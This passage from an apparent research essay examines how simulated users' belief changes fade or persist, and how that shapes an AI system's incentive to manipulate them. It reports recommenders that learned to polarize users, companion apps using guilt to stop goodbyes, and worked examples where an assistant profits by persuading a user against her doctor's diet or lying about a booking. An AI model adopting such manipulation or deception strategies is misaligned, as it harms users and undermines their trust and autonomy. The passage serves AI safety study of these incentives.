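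*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the time between sessions. Its simulated patients have alcohol use disorder and see an AI therapist once a week for four weeks. Each patient has scores from 1 to 5 for ten states, such as hopelessness, craving and confidence in staying sober, and a model updates them after every message from the therapist. After each session, a model uses the scores and all the transcripts to write the patient's journal for the following week and revise the scores. It also determines, for example, whether the patient relapsed or quit therapy, and how much the patient blames the therapist. *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) had already used invented events between sessions, such as a relapse at a party, in a system for training human counsellors.

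These patients can suffer from bad advice and then leave treatment. One patient's journal recorded that the therapist had told him to go and enjoy his bottle, and that he had spent the week doing so. The design included six kinds of therapist, one of them instructed to be harmful. Each kind gave 30 courses of treatment of up to four sessions, which allowed for 720 sessions in total. The paper reports 369, presumably because so many patients quit or died before completing the course.

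Nine psychology and health professionals and graduate students reviewed a sample of the simulations. They gave the invented weeks 4.27 out of 5 for making clinical sense, the highest of their eight ratings. The model determines how much of a session's effect survives, but the reviewers didn't compare this with follow-up data from real patients, so their rating doesn't show whether the effects fade at an accurate rate. The experiment also doesn't show what a system would learn if the patients' approval were its reward, because the therapists were systems that had already been trained.

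In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 days of everyday life in which some consequences of an action arrive later. They suggest such simulations could help train AI assistants as well as test them. If a developer used one to train an assistant on users' approval, the assistant's incentive to manipulate would depend partly on how much of an early change in the simulated user's beliefs lasted until day 60.

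## Simulated users whose changes persist or fade by a fixed rule

When a simulated user is a set of equations, the update rule determines how much of an early change lasts. Most of these users come from research on recommender systems, and under the usual rule, a preference stays wherever the recommendations have moved it.

### No return, partial return and full return

The general rule from earlier only adds the effect of each item shown to the current preference. To make a user return, the modeller has to choose a resting point and add a pull towards it:

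next preference = current preference + effect of the item shown + r × (resting point − current preference)

Here r is the share of the remaining distance to the resting point that the user covers in each step. The user returns fully if the resting point is their original preference, and partially if it lies between the original and changed preferences.

Suppose a user's support for a policy is 40 out of 100, one message raises it to 60, and nothing else happens for ten steps. The two users whose support returns toward a resting point both have r = 0.3. The resting point is 40 for the full return and 48 for the partial one, so the user with the partial return permanently keeps 8 of the 20 points gained, or 40%.

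| Step | No return | Partial return | Full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 60 | 56.4 | 54.0 |
| 2 | 60 | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 60 | 52.1 | 46.9 |
| 4 | 60 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| 5 | 60 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| 6 | 60 | 49.4 | 42.4 |
| 7 | 60 | 49.0 | 41.6 |
| 8 | 60 | 48.7 | 41.2 |
| 9 | 60 | 48.5 | 40.8 |
| 10 | 60 | 48.3 | 40.6 |

After ten steps, 100%, 42% and 3% of the push remain. If the return were slower, with r = 0.01, the full-return user would still be at 58 after ten steps, and a short test could hardly distinguish that user from a permanent-shift user.

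### Making users easier to please

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) simulates a feed that draws on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. Each user is modelled as three probabilities of clicking on an item, one for each source. A "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing items and 10% of the others.

A user's chances of clicking change only when the program recommends an item from the other political side. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing item, the program multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way. The rule simplifies a finding that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people on social media more polarized. Chances of clicking can't rise above 75%, and no term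 pulls them back towards their starting values.

Each run lasted 30 recommendations, and the recommender received one point of reward per click. It learned to spend roughly the first quarter identifying which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed items from the opposing side, although the user seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed items from the user's own side, which the user was now more likely to click on. Centrists, whom the polarizing rule doesn't affect, got what they already liked. The recommender used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

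This strategy depends on the change lasting. In the second half of the run, the recommender shows items that have no effect on the user's preferences, so the user stays polarized only because those preferences don't drift back. The strategy also gained little over a crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source. That policy earned a similar reward, perhaps partly because some of its random choices also polarized users. Still, the recommender learned the manipulative strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

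In their 2022 work on recommender systems, Carroll and colleagues gave the recommender a different reason to shift users' preferences. Each preference and each item is a direction on a circle, measured in degrees. Users enjoy an item more the closer it is to their preference, but they choose partly at random. Users with preferences near 80° or 270° choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

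At each step, users are more likely to adopt a preference that would make their expected feed more enjoyable. They judge a possible new preference roughly like this:

value = 0.9 × enjoyment judged by the current preference + 0.1 × enjoyment judged by the new preference

The simulated users expect the next feed to consist mostly of whatever was most common in the last one, so when a feed is full of one kind of item, they benefit from liking that kind. The weight of 0.9 slows change but doesn't return users to their earlier preferences. Once a user has moved from 130° to 150°, the weight slows movement away from 150°.

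Users' preferences started around 130° on the circle, and each run lasted ten steps. A recommender with a long horizon drove them strongly towards one region, and one that considered only the next step did so less strongly. The long-horizon system obtained more engagement, 7.49 against the short-horizon system's 5.71, but scored only −0.08 against 1.99 when the researchers valued the chosen items by users' starting preferences. Under random recommendations, preferences also drifted, but towards the opposite region. This model therefore does pull preferences, but towards the regions where users are predictable.

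Carroll and colleagues also trained a long-horizon system with a penalty for shifting users' preferences away from their original ones and from those they would drift to under random recommendations. Its engagement was 5.28, and its score by the original preferences was 6.21. They acknowledge choosing a setting in which a system would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the experiment shows that such manipulation is possible but not how common it is.

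A second model used records of what users saw and chose to estimate how their preferences change. With records from real users, this method might detect fading without anyone specifying a rule for it. But in the experiment, the model learned from 7,500 ten-step runs with the simulated users, whose preferences had no tendency to return to their starting point.

### Polarizing users on purpose

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulated a developer who wants to change users' politics. Beliefs run from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and d is an item's position minus the user's belief. The update is:

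next belief = current belief + m × d(1 − d²)

Here m combines several factors, such as how malleable the user is and how engaged they are with the platform. Users move towards an item less than 1 away from their position and away from one further off. A user at 0.2 therefore moves up the scale after seeing an item at 0.5, and also after seeing one at −1. One factor in m, called "extremes decay", only makes moves towards the ends of the scale smaller. Despite its name, it doesn't model forgetting, because it never moves a belief back.

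Runs lasted up to 500 recommendations but ended early if the user lost patience and quit. One system got a reward only for clicks on far-left and far-right items. It learned to show moderate users mildly partisan items first, which made them more engaged and so easier to influence, and then to show them more extreme items. Users who stayed ended up near −0.8 or 0.8, but almost half of the centrists quit before then. The system's click rate was 59%, compared with 60% for a system rewarded for every click.

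The simulated users have no tendency to drift back to their earlier beliefs, but this probably matters less here than for Evans and Kasirzadeh. The system kept showing extreme items after users had become extreme, and under this rule a nearby item pulls the belief towards itself. Even users who tended to drift back might therefore have stayed polarized while the feed continued. The simulation can't show what would happen if users left the platform for a month, because every step includes a recommendation.

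### Users with a resting point

*Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* has a rule that does bring users back. It represents hedonic adaptation, the tendency of people's happiness to return to a baseline after a change:

change in preference = r × (baseline − current preference)

The fixed baseline can differ from the user's starting preference. If Alice begins by disliking sports but her baseline includes liking them, this rule makes her like sports more even if she never sees any. A modeller who wants the rule to undo persuasion has to set the baseline to Alice's original preference.

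In the simulations, r was 0.01. The researchers combined this pull with mere exposure, the tendency to like what we see often, which moved the preference 10% of the way towards each item shown. If the recommender keeps showing the same item, the two pulls balance when the user has moved 91% of the way from the baseline to that item, so the return is weak while the recommendations continue. If they stopped, half of the change would fade in about 69 steps.

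Mere exposure also produces a kind of forgetting, but only when the user sees new items. Each new item moves the preference 10% of the way towards itself, so the influence of an older item shrinks by 10% each time and halves after about seven new items.

The evidence for hedonic adaptation mostly concerns enjoyment over short periods. In one experiment, students chose a sticker and put it on an everyday object, and their happiness with it fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days. In another, people's liking for a song dropped by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute into it. Tiring of a song is rather different from abandoning an opinion. The researchers didn't fit the rate of 0.01 to these results or test the model on data from a working recommender.

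Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021) modelled satiation, in which people enjoy something less after repeated exposure. They point out that recommender algorithms usually treat preferences as fixed. A satiated listener can enjoy a song again after a break, so in this case the return to baseline restores a liking that repetition had reduced.

### The memory discount in RecSim

RecSim, Google's platform for simulating recommender systems, has an explicit forgetting term. RecSim's *Developing an Environment* (2019), a tutorial for the platform, builds a user who chooses between "chocolate", which is tempting but lowers satisfaction over time, and "kale", which is duller but raises it. A running total keeps track of the user's diet:

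next total = memory discount × current total + 2(k − 0.5) + noise

Here k runs from 0 for pure chocolate to 1 for pure kale, and satisfaction rises with the total along an S-shaped curve. The tutorial also calls the memory discount a "forgetting factor". With a discount of 0.9, for example, each new item reduces the influence of all earlier items by a tenth.

The forgetting factor differs from the fading of a changed belief because it acts on the user's satisfaction and pulls everyone towards the same neutral level. Users begin each session at random levels of satisfaction, so it moves a user who starts out very satisfied away from their starting level. It also applies only when the user consumes something, so a week away from the platform leaves satisfaction unchanged.

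The tutorial's formula adds the term for the item's content, but its code subtracts it, so anyone who reuses the example should check that sign. The forgetting term is the same in both.

*FedSlate* (2024) tests a new recommender on the chocolate-and-kale scenario. It uses the same rule and also describes the discount as specific to each user. The tutorial, however, gives all its users the same discount and varies only their starting satisfaction.

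### Memory stores for language-model users

A program can apply similar rules to a prompted language model if it keeps a store of earlier messages. The simplest rule is to give the store a fixed size. If the store in the ten-step example held the last five messages and one neutral message arrived at each step, the user's support would stay at about 60 until the fifth neutral message pushed the persuasive one out. Support would then drop straight to 40, whereas fading in people is more gradual.

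A decay coefficient gives a smoother curve. The program multiplies the weight of every stored message by a fixed number at each step. If influence were proportional to weight, a coefficient of 0.7 would produce the full-return column in the table. Agarwal and Brown (2024) apply such a discount to an agent's memory of its past choices in a mathematical study of recommendations. In one case they analyse, they assume that the effective length of the memory grows with the length of the whole run. They make this assumption for the theory and don't base it on measurements of anyone's memory.

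These stores control which messages the language model receives, but not how it responds to them. A message with a low weight may affect the response more than one with a high weight. Storing the belief itself as a number outside the language model is more reliable.

### The Bayesian belief layer

*Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, built for simulated societies in which many language-model agents discuss a question and influence one another. Agents in these simulations tend to converge on the biases of the underlying model, whatever characters researchers assign them.

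Each agent keeps two tallies, A for evidence in favour of a position and B for evidence against it. Its belief is A / (A + B). When the agent speaks, the program describes this belief in words, such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and a language model writes a comment that expresses it. A second model reads the comment and scores it from 0 to 1 according to how strongly it supports the position. Every listener then updates its tallies with this score, e:

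new A = A₀ + 0.7 × (A − A₀) + e

new B = B₀ + 0.7 × (B − B₀) + (1 − e)

The agent starts with the tallies A₀ and B₀, which never fade. Each time it hears something new, the forgetting factor of 0.7 removes 30% of the evidence it has gathered since the start. The sum A₀ + B₀, which the researchers call κ, determines how stubborn the agent is, because one more unit of evidence makes little difference to a large tally.

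The same update can be written as a change in the belief b, where b₀ is the initial belief and n is the sum of the two new tallies:

new b = b + (e − b)/n + 0.3κ(b₀ − b)/n

The second term moves the agent towards what it has just heard, and the third pulls it back to its initial opinion. Without forgetting, the factor is 1 instead of 0.7 and the third term disappears.

For example, an agent might start with A₀ = 0.8 and B₀ = 3.2, which gives it an initial belief of 0.2. A persuader makes ten comments, each scored 1, and then other agents make ten comments, each scored 0.2.

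| | Start | After ten persuasive comments | After ten more comments scored 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting factor 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| No forgetting | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

With forgetting, the belief has almost reached its limit after ten comments, because each new comment only replaces fading evidence. Without forgetting, the belief would keep approaching 1 for as long as the persuader continued.

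How fully the agent's belief returns depends on what the agent hears after the persuasion. If everyone fell silent after the tenth persuasive comment, the belief would stay at 0.56 indefinitely, because the tallies change only when the agent hears something. If the later comments were scored 0.5, the belief would settle between 0.2 and 0.5.

### Why forgetting keeps disagreement alive

Akbar and colleagues prove that if agents never forget, every connected population reaches consensus, however stubborn its members are. After an agent has heard t comments, its initial opinion has a weight of κ / (κ + t). For the agent in the example, whose κ is 4, that weight is 29% after ten comments and 0.4% after a thousand. As the weight approaches zero, each agent's belief approaches the average of what it has heard. Because the agents hear one another, their beliefs converge.

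With a forgetting factor of 0.7, an agent's initial opinion keeps a permanent weight of 0.3κ / (0.3κ + 1). The weight is 55% when κ is 4 and 83% when κ is 16, so stubborn agents with different starting opinions never fully agree. The weight is only 3% when κ is 0.1, so very pliable agents still reach consensus.

The researchers checked this with groups of 20 agents discussing transport policy in an invented town. Stubborn agents held the extreme views, and pliable ones held views in between. The variance of the agents' final beliefs was 0.053 with forgetting, when GPT-5.4-mini wrote and scored the comments, and about 0.0001 without forgetting.

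The pull towards the initial opinion also stops small errors from accumulating. Groups of very pliable agents whose average belief started at 0.50 ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, but at 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The last two models distorted opinions slightly in one direction whenever they expressed or scored them, and the agents' pull towards their initial opinions was too weak to offset this. In a test for manipulation, such a drift could be mistaken for an effect of the system being tested. Running the same simulated users with a neutral system would help to reveal the drift.

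### Where the forgetting constants come from

None of these forgetting constants came from measurements of how long people stay persuaded.

| Model | What fades | Constant | Half-life | What counts as a step | How the researchers set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* | Distance from a baseline | 0.01 | 69 steps | One recommendation | Chosen for the simulation |
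| RecSim | Effect of the user's diet on satisfaction | Memory discount | Depends on the discount | One item consumed | A setting the developer can change |
| Agarwal and Brown | Memory of past choices | Discount factor | Depends on the discount | One round of recommendations | Assumed for the theory |
| Akbar and colleagues | Evidence heard | 0.7 | 2 comments | One comment heard | Chosen to keep disagreement alive |

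Akbar and colleagues tried seven values of the factor, from 0.5 to 1, in the equations alone before running any language models. Disagreement between stubborn agents lasted whenever the factor was below 1. The variance was 0.056 at a factor of 0.7 and only slightly higher, 0.066, at 0.5. They chose 0.7 because it gave the group behaviour they wanted. They compared the results with classical theories of opinion and say that the simulations don't predict how human opinions change.

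Models with no pull back toward the starting point also contain a forgetting constant, because leaving out the pull is the same as setting r to zero. Evans and Kasirzadeh, Carroll and colleagues, and Sparr based parts of their rules on research about people, but none of them estimated that value from follow-up data. Moore and colleagues fitted their belief-tracing simulator to real dialogues, which brings it closer to human behaviour, but those dialogues cover belief change only within a conversation.

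Even a well-chosen constant would need to be tied to calendar time. The one-month follow-up of political dialogues with AI implied a half-life of about 23 days. The hedonic adaptation constant of 0.01 would match that for someone who saw three recommendations a day, but would give a half-life of less than a day for someone who saw a hundred. A forgetting factor of 0.7 would match it only if the user heard one comment every 12 days. In the simulation, each agent heard 19 comments per round, so by the end of the next round a comment had about a thousandth of its original weight.

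## What a manipulation is worth when its effect resets, fades or stays

How quickly a simulated user forgets determines how long a system can keep collecting approval from one change of mind. The calculation below illustrates how much difference this makes, but it is not a published result. Its rates of fading come from studies of people, and the other numbers are invented.

### One push, four kinds of user

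Suppose Alice talks to her assistant once a week. In one conversation, the assistant could argue that her doctor's diet is pointless. This would irritate her and lower that week's approval by 3 units compared with being agreeable, before counting any benefit from persuading her. Once persuaded, she is easier to please, which adds 1 unit of approval in that conversation and in each later one while the full effect lasts. When half the effect has faded, it adds half a unit. The developer trains the assistant to maximize total approval across conversations, with a discount δ of 0.99, so each week's approval counts for 1% less than the previous week's.

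If a share ρ of the effect survives each week, the push adds 1 unit now, δρ next week, (δρ)² the week after, and so on. The sum is the push's gross value:

gross value = 1 + δρ + (δρ)² + ... = 1 / (1 - δρ)

The push pays if this is more than its cost of 3.

For a user who resets, with each conversation as an episode, ρ is 0 and the gross value is 1, so the assistant loses 2 units and has no reason to manipulate. For a user whose beliefs shift permanently, ρ is 1 and the gross value is 1/0.01, or 100, so the assistant gains 97 units.

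*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that about 40% of the effect on people remained after a month, or about 4.35 weeks. If a user forgets at a constant rate, the weekly retention is therefore 0.4 to the power 1/4.35, or about 0.81. The gross value is then 1/(1 - 0.99 × 0.81), or about 5, and the assistant gains about 2 units.

The fourth user keeps a durable residue of 14%, the share that Hackenburg and colleagues found after some ten months. This user's gross value has two parts:

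gross value = f / (1 - δ) + (1 - f) / (1 - δs)

Here f is the residue and s is the weekly retention of the part that fades. The residue is worth 0.14 × 100, or 14. For 40% of the effect to remain after a month, the fading part must shrink from 86% to 26% of the original effect, so s is (0.26/0.86) to the power 1/4.35, or about 0.76. The fading part is worth 0.86/(1 - 0.99 × 0.76), or about 3.5, so the total is about 17.5.

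| User | Left after a month | Left after ten months | Gross value | Gain after the cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting | 0% | 0% | 1 | -2 |
| Constant fading | 40% | About 0% | 5 | 2 |
| Fading to a residue | 40% | 14% | 17.5 | 14.5 |
| Permanent shift | 100% | 100% | 100 | 97 |

A test using the resetting user would show no incentive for a push that yields a net gain with both of the users who forget as people do. A test using the permanent-shift user would show the incentive but overstate the push's gross value, by a factor of nearly 6 if some of the effect lasts in people and 20 if none does.

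A resetting user can also produce the opposite error if the episodes are long, because the effect of a push doesn't fade within an episode. In an episode of fifty weekly conversations, a push at the start would be worth about 40. For the user with a residue, the same push would be worth about 9 over those fifty weeks.

### How much rests on the residue

The residue supplies 14 of the 17.5 units. About 5 of those 14 come from the first ten months. The other 9 or so depend on the assumption that the residue lasts longer, because no study has observed the later period. If the residue vanished after ten months, the push would be worth about 8.5 units.

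If a quarter of the effect fades with a half-life of a year, as in the alternative described earlier, the gross value is about 13. The ten-month figure is also imprecise. Its likely range is a residue of 3% to 26%, which gives a gross value of about 8 to 28. A push that requires giving up 3 has a net gain under all these assumptions, but the size of the incentive is very uncertain.

A more serious doubt is about the calculation's assumption that a seventh of the original change in belief produces a seventh of the extra approval. Alice may stop objecting to burgers only when her worry falls below some level. The small change that remains might then produce no extra approval, and the push would be worth only what it produced in the first few weeks.

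### Cost, discount and frequency of contact

A push is worthwhile only if it means giving up less than its gross value. One that means giving up half a unit is worthwhile with all four users. At 10 units, a push is worthwhile only with the residue user and the permanent-shift user, and at 50, only with the permanent-shift user. Tests on resetting and permanent-shift users therefore give different results for every push that means giving up between 1 and 100 units.

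The discount matters most for the parts of an effect that last. The table shows the gross value under four discounts.

| Weekly discount | Weight of approval a year later | Resetting | Constant fading | Fading to a residue | Permanent shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4% | 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 7% | 1 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 59% | 1 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 1 | 5.2 | 144 | 1,000 |

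Whether 14% of the effect survives until next year matters little if the system gives almost no weight to approval that far ahead. If it gives next year's approval almost as much weight as this week's, the surviving 14% accounts for nearly all of the incentive to manipulate. A developer who trains systems over longer horizons therefore needs better evidence about what people still believe after a year, and evidence from the first month becomes less useful.

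If none of a push's effect is permanent, its value has a ceiling of 1/(1 - 0.81), or about 5.3, which it approaches as the discount approaches 1. A push that reduces reward by 6 is therefore never worthwhile, however far ahead the system looks. If any of the effect is permanent, the value has no ceiling. This limits what we can conclude from the theorem by Carroll and colleagues that a long enough horizon creates an incentive to influence users who can never change back. When the effect fades completely, a single push adds nothing to long-run average reward, so the incentive has to come from repeated pushes.

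The value of a push also depends on how often people use the system, because beliefs fade with time while the system collects approval at each conversation. Suppose the effect fades at the same constant weekly rate however often Alice talks to the assistant. If she talks to it every day, a push is worth about 32 units, because she has many conversations before the effect wears off. If she talks to it once a month, the push is worth only 1.6 units and is no longer worthwhile. A testbed that counts conversations but doesn't track the time between them can't distinguish the two cases.

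### Keeping a fading belief in place

Fading also changes the form a profitable manipulation takes. The assistant has to persuade a permanent-shift user only once. With constant fading, Alice loses 19% of the shift each week, so the assistant has to restore that much every week to keep her fully persuaded.

If the deduction for a push is proportional to its size, renewing the push subtracts 0.57 units a week (0.19 × 3) and preserves 1 unit of extra approval. Over the whole future, the extra approval adds 100 units, the first push subtracts 3 and the renewals subtract about 56, so the assistant gains about 41 units. Without the renewals, it would gain 2.

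Alice might instead find every attempt equally irritating, however much of the effect it restores. If each attempt loses the assistant 3 units and restores the full shift, the assistant gains most by waiting about nine weeks between attempts, until only 15% of the effect is left. Its total gain is then about 16 units. The assistant still benefits from repeated contact, but through an occasional argument instead of a steady stream of hints.

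If 14% of each renewal's effect also lasts, the lasting part builds up, and the amount that needs renewing halves about every 20 weeks. This assumes that the effects of repeated pushes add up, which studies of people haven't established.

Marketing researchers have long used the same reasoning for advertising. *Assessing the effect of advertising expenditures upon sales*, a 2018 paper, starts from the Nerlove-Arrow model, a standard in the field, in which past advertising builds up a stock of goodwill:

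change in goodwill = effectiveness × spending - forgetting rate × goodwill

To hold goodwill steady, a company has to keep spending enough to replace what customers forget.

A system can earn reward by repeating a manipulation whose effect doesn't last. In the example by Carroll and colleagues, Bob returns to his natural state as soon as the system stops showing him conspiracy content, so the system has to show it at every step. But Bob dislikes only the first showing, so each later one earns reward. A user who forgets at once therefore offers little protection against manipulation that people come to like, if the episode is long enough for the system to repeat it.

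A persuader may not get enough chances to renew an effect before much of it fades. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants whose chatbot argued for universal basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8, or about one mention every three to four weeks. At a weekly retention of 0.81, roughly half of any effect would fade between mentions. Velez and colleagues also note that a chatbot that raises a political topic unprompted risks being detected and used less, so each attempt may become riskier as attempts become more frequent.

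To measure the value of repeating a persuasive conversation to maintain its effect, researchers would need to vary how often people have it. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the necessary data. In the study, 770 Italian adults each discussed one topic with the same model in four weekly sessions and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. But everyone followed the same weekly schedule, and the models were told to point out fallacies, not to argue for a fixed position, so the data can show whether opinions keep moving from week to week but not what a persuader gains from an extra session.

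The two patterns also look different in test records. If users' beliefs shift permanently, a manipulative system might push in the first conversation and behave well in the next fifty, so a tester who samples later conversations would find nothing wrong. If users forget, the pushes would recur. Even if either pattern would increase reward, training may not produce it.

### Resets remove penalties too

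The lasting effects of a manipulation considered so far have all been gains. Resets also erase lasting losses, such as the distrust people feel after catching a lie, and the same method can put a value on those losses.

Suppose the assistant tells Alice that it has booked her a table when the booking has failed. The lie earns 1 unit because she is pleased. Before the next conversation she finds out, and while she is fully wary she gives 0.3 units less approval each week. If a share ρ of her wariness survives each week, the lie is worth:

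1 - 0.3 × δ / (1 - δρ)

With a resetting user, there is no later loss and the lie is worth 1. If wariness fades as persuasion does, with ρ at 0.81, the later loss is 1.5 units and the lie costs the assistant half a unit overall. If Alice never forgives, it costs nearly 29. The resetting user now makes manipulation look better than it is, and the user who never forgets makes it look far worse. (The weekly retention of 0.81 is borrowed from political persuasion. Distrust of a chatbot could easily last longer.)

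*RLHS* shows that ratings collected too early can hide a large drop in satisfaction. In an experiment, 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings saw its average score fall from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 once people knew the outcome, and the regret rate was 64%. For the chatbot trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome, the average score barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, and the regret rate was 23%. A test that ended with the conversation would have rated the two about equally, with the misleading one slightly ahead. However, participants learned the outcome in the same session, so the experiment doesn't show how long their dissatisfaction would have lasted.

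Google has measured lasting wariness directly, with a comparison much like the one between persistent and resetting users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company tests a change to its search advertisements. One group of users sees the changed advertisements for weeks. A second group also sees them, but Google picks its members afresh each day from people who nearly always see the ordinary version. Both groups see the same advertisements on any given day, so a difference in how often they click must come from what the first group has learned.

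Users' willingness to click drifted towards a new level over these studies, which typically lasted about three months. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about 50% over two years. A short test can suggest that more advertisements bring in more money, because it ends before users learn to ignore the advertisements. A testbed whose simulated users reset after each episode also misses this kind of learning, however many episodes it runs.

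The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes changes in clicking to the quality of the advertisements people saw or clicked on earlier, and good ones also make people more willing to click. A system can therefore benefit later from building trust now, for instance by admitting that a booking has failed and accepting a poor rating. Simulated users that reset hide this later benefit to the system, just as they hide the benefit of changing Alice's mind about her diet.

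The size of these penalties depends on whether people notice. In the booking example with fading wariness, the lie's gain equals its penalty when two thirds of users find out, and exceeds it when fewer do. Someone who arrives at the restaurant to find no table will notice, but a false claim in an argument is harder to catch. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's impression that it had lied or made things up. So for false arguments, leaving out the penalty may be a small error.

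Most of the permanent-shift users described earlier don't correct the problem, because their equations include what they like but not how far they trust the recommender. The recommender's gains from manipulation last forever, and it still faces no penalty. Sparr's users are a partial exception because they can lose patience and quit.

### Manipulation that pays at once

One could object that most of this matters little, because a lot of manipulation is rewarded immediately. Flattery doesn't irritate anyone, so it carries no penalty and has positive value even with a user who forgets everything. Most of the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues observed was of this kind.

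Attempts to stop people from leaving a conversation are another example. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined replies to 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot. 37% of the replies used an emotionally manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In controlled experiments, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

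Hinting that the user is missing something, which exploits curiosity, worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It didn't require a long relationship or a lasting change of belief, so a test with simulated users whose beliefs reset should be able to detect it.

The objection is right that such an incentive exists. If a tactic raises approval or engagement within one conversation, that immediate gain remains however quickly users forget between conversations.

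But the later effects still determine how much the tactic is worth in the long run. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single farewell exchange from an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 45.6 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 73.8 when the chatbot tried to restrain the user from leaving, and 70.0 when it claimed that leaving would hurt it. When the chatbot hinted at something the user would miss, the average was 43.0, which was not significantly different from the neutral reply.

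Participants stated these intentions after one imagined exchange, and users could tire of a curiosity hook by the twentieth goodbye. Still, the results suggest that tactics which all prolong a conversation can differ greatly in how many users they drive away. Training a system on simulated users who can never leave for good gives it no incentive to use the curiosity hook rather than the restraint, while training it on real users might favor the tactic they don't resent.

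## Which long-run incentives a training run brings out

When a test finds no manipulation, there may be no incentive to manipulate, or the training method may have failed to find the incentive. In the second case, a different method could produce manipulation with the same users and the same reward.

### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would increase reward. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is called hidden.

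A recommender scored on predicting clicks, for example, has an incentive to drive away readers who are hard to predict. An algorithm that doesn't account for its own effect on who comes back won't learn to do this, so its behavior won't show the incentive. Another algorithm might account for that effect and still not drive readers away, because it is too hard to work out which articles do so, or because learning to predict clicks better raises its score more.

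An incentive hidden from the learner looks the same to an observer as one the learner has failed to pursue, because neither produces bad behaviour. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### A game against one's own last move

One environment is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

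| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a unit and raises the next step's reward by one unit. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −1/2. Cooperation still counts as failing the test, because the researchers want an agent that maximizes only its present reward, as a designer might want a recommender that never gives up present reward to change its audience. They set the discount factor to zero, so each step is its own episode, and only the previous move carries over.

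If the agent were Alice's assistant, cooperating would mean influencing her in a way that irritates her a little today, pleases her in the next conversation and then wears off completely. The incentive would still exist, because the assistant could influence her again in every conversation. If the program erased the previous move before each step, there would be no such incentive.

The other environment is a prediction task with two random numbers, both averaging zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all the variation from the first number at the next step. The learner can therefore make its next task easier by making a prediction that scores worse now.

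Ordinary short-sighted algorithms passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that compares several learners and keeps the better ones. Their main example was population-based training, which regularly overwrites the worst-performing 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. They ran the game with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the learners often came to cooperate, although the rewards and each learner's own algorithm had not changed.

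The outer loop can reveal the incentive by scoring learners over a longer period. The researchers also tried replacing population-based training with a different outer loop. Agents again learned to cooperate when this loop maximized total reward over several steps, but not when it maximized reward over only one.

Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step, so a longer period can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it also exploits a correlation between current and past cooperation, since an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step and is collecting the benefit. Suppose five agents all cooperate and one switches to defecting. The defector gets 1/2 at first, and the outer loop copies it. One step later, its earlier defection reduces its payoff to −1/2, while the remaining cooperators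 still get 0.

The same correlation can mislead an algorithm with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates the average reward of each action. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly gets −1/2 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperating can look at least as good. Q-learning failed the test in 10 of 30 runs, and the failures persisted when the researchers extended some runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions carefully to produce these failures. With ordinary starting conditions, the agent always learned to defect.

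### Hiding the incentive again

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, in which several learners rotate through copies of the environment. A learner that changes one copy for later reward soon moves to another, so a different learner gets the benefit. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although it still reached 20% in the smallest population when comparisons came at every step. With swapping, Q-learning never settled on cooperation.

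Resetting a simulated user also stops the learner from benefiting later, but it does so by removing the incentive from the environment, so no algorithm can find it there. Swapping leaves the users changed and only prevents the learner that changed them from benefiting.

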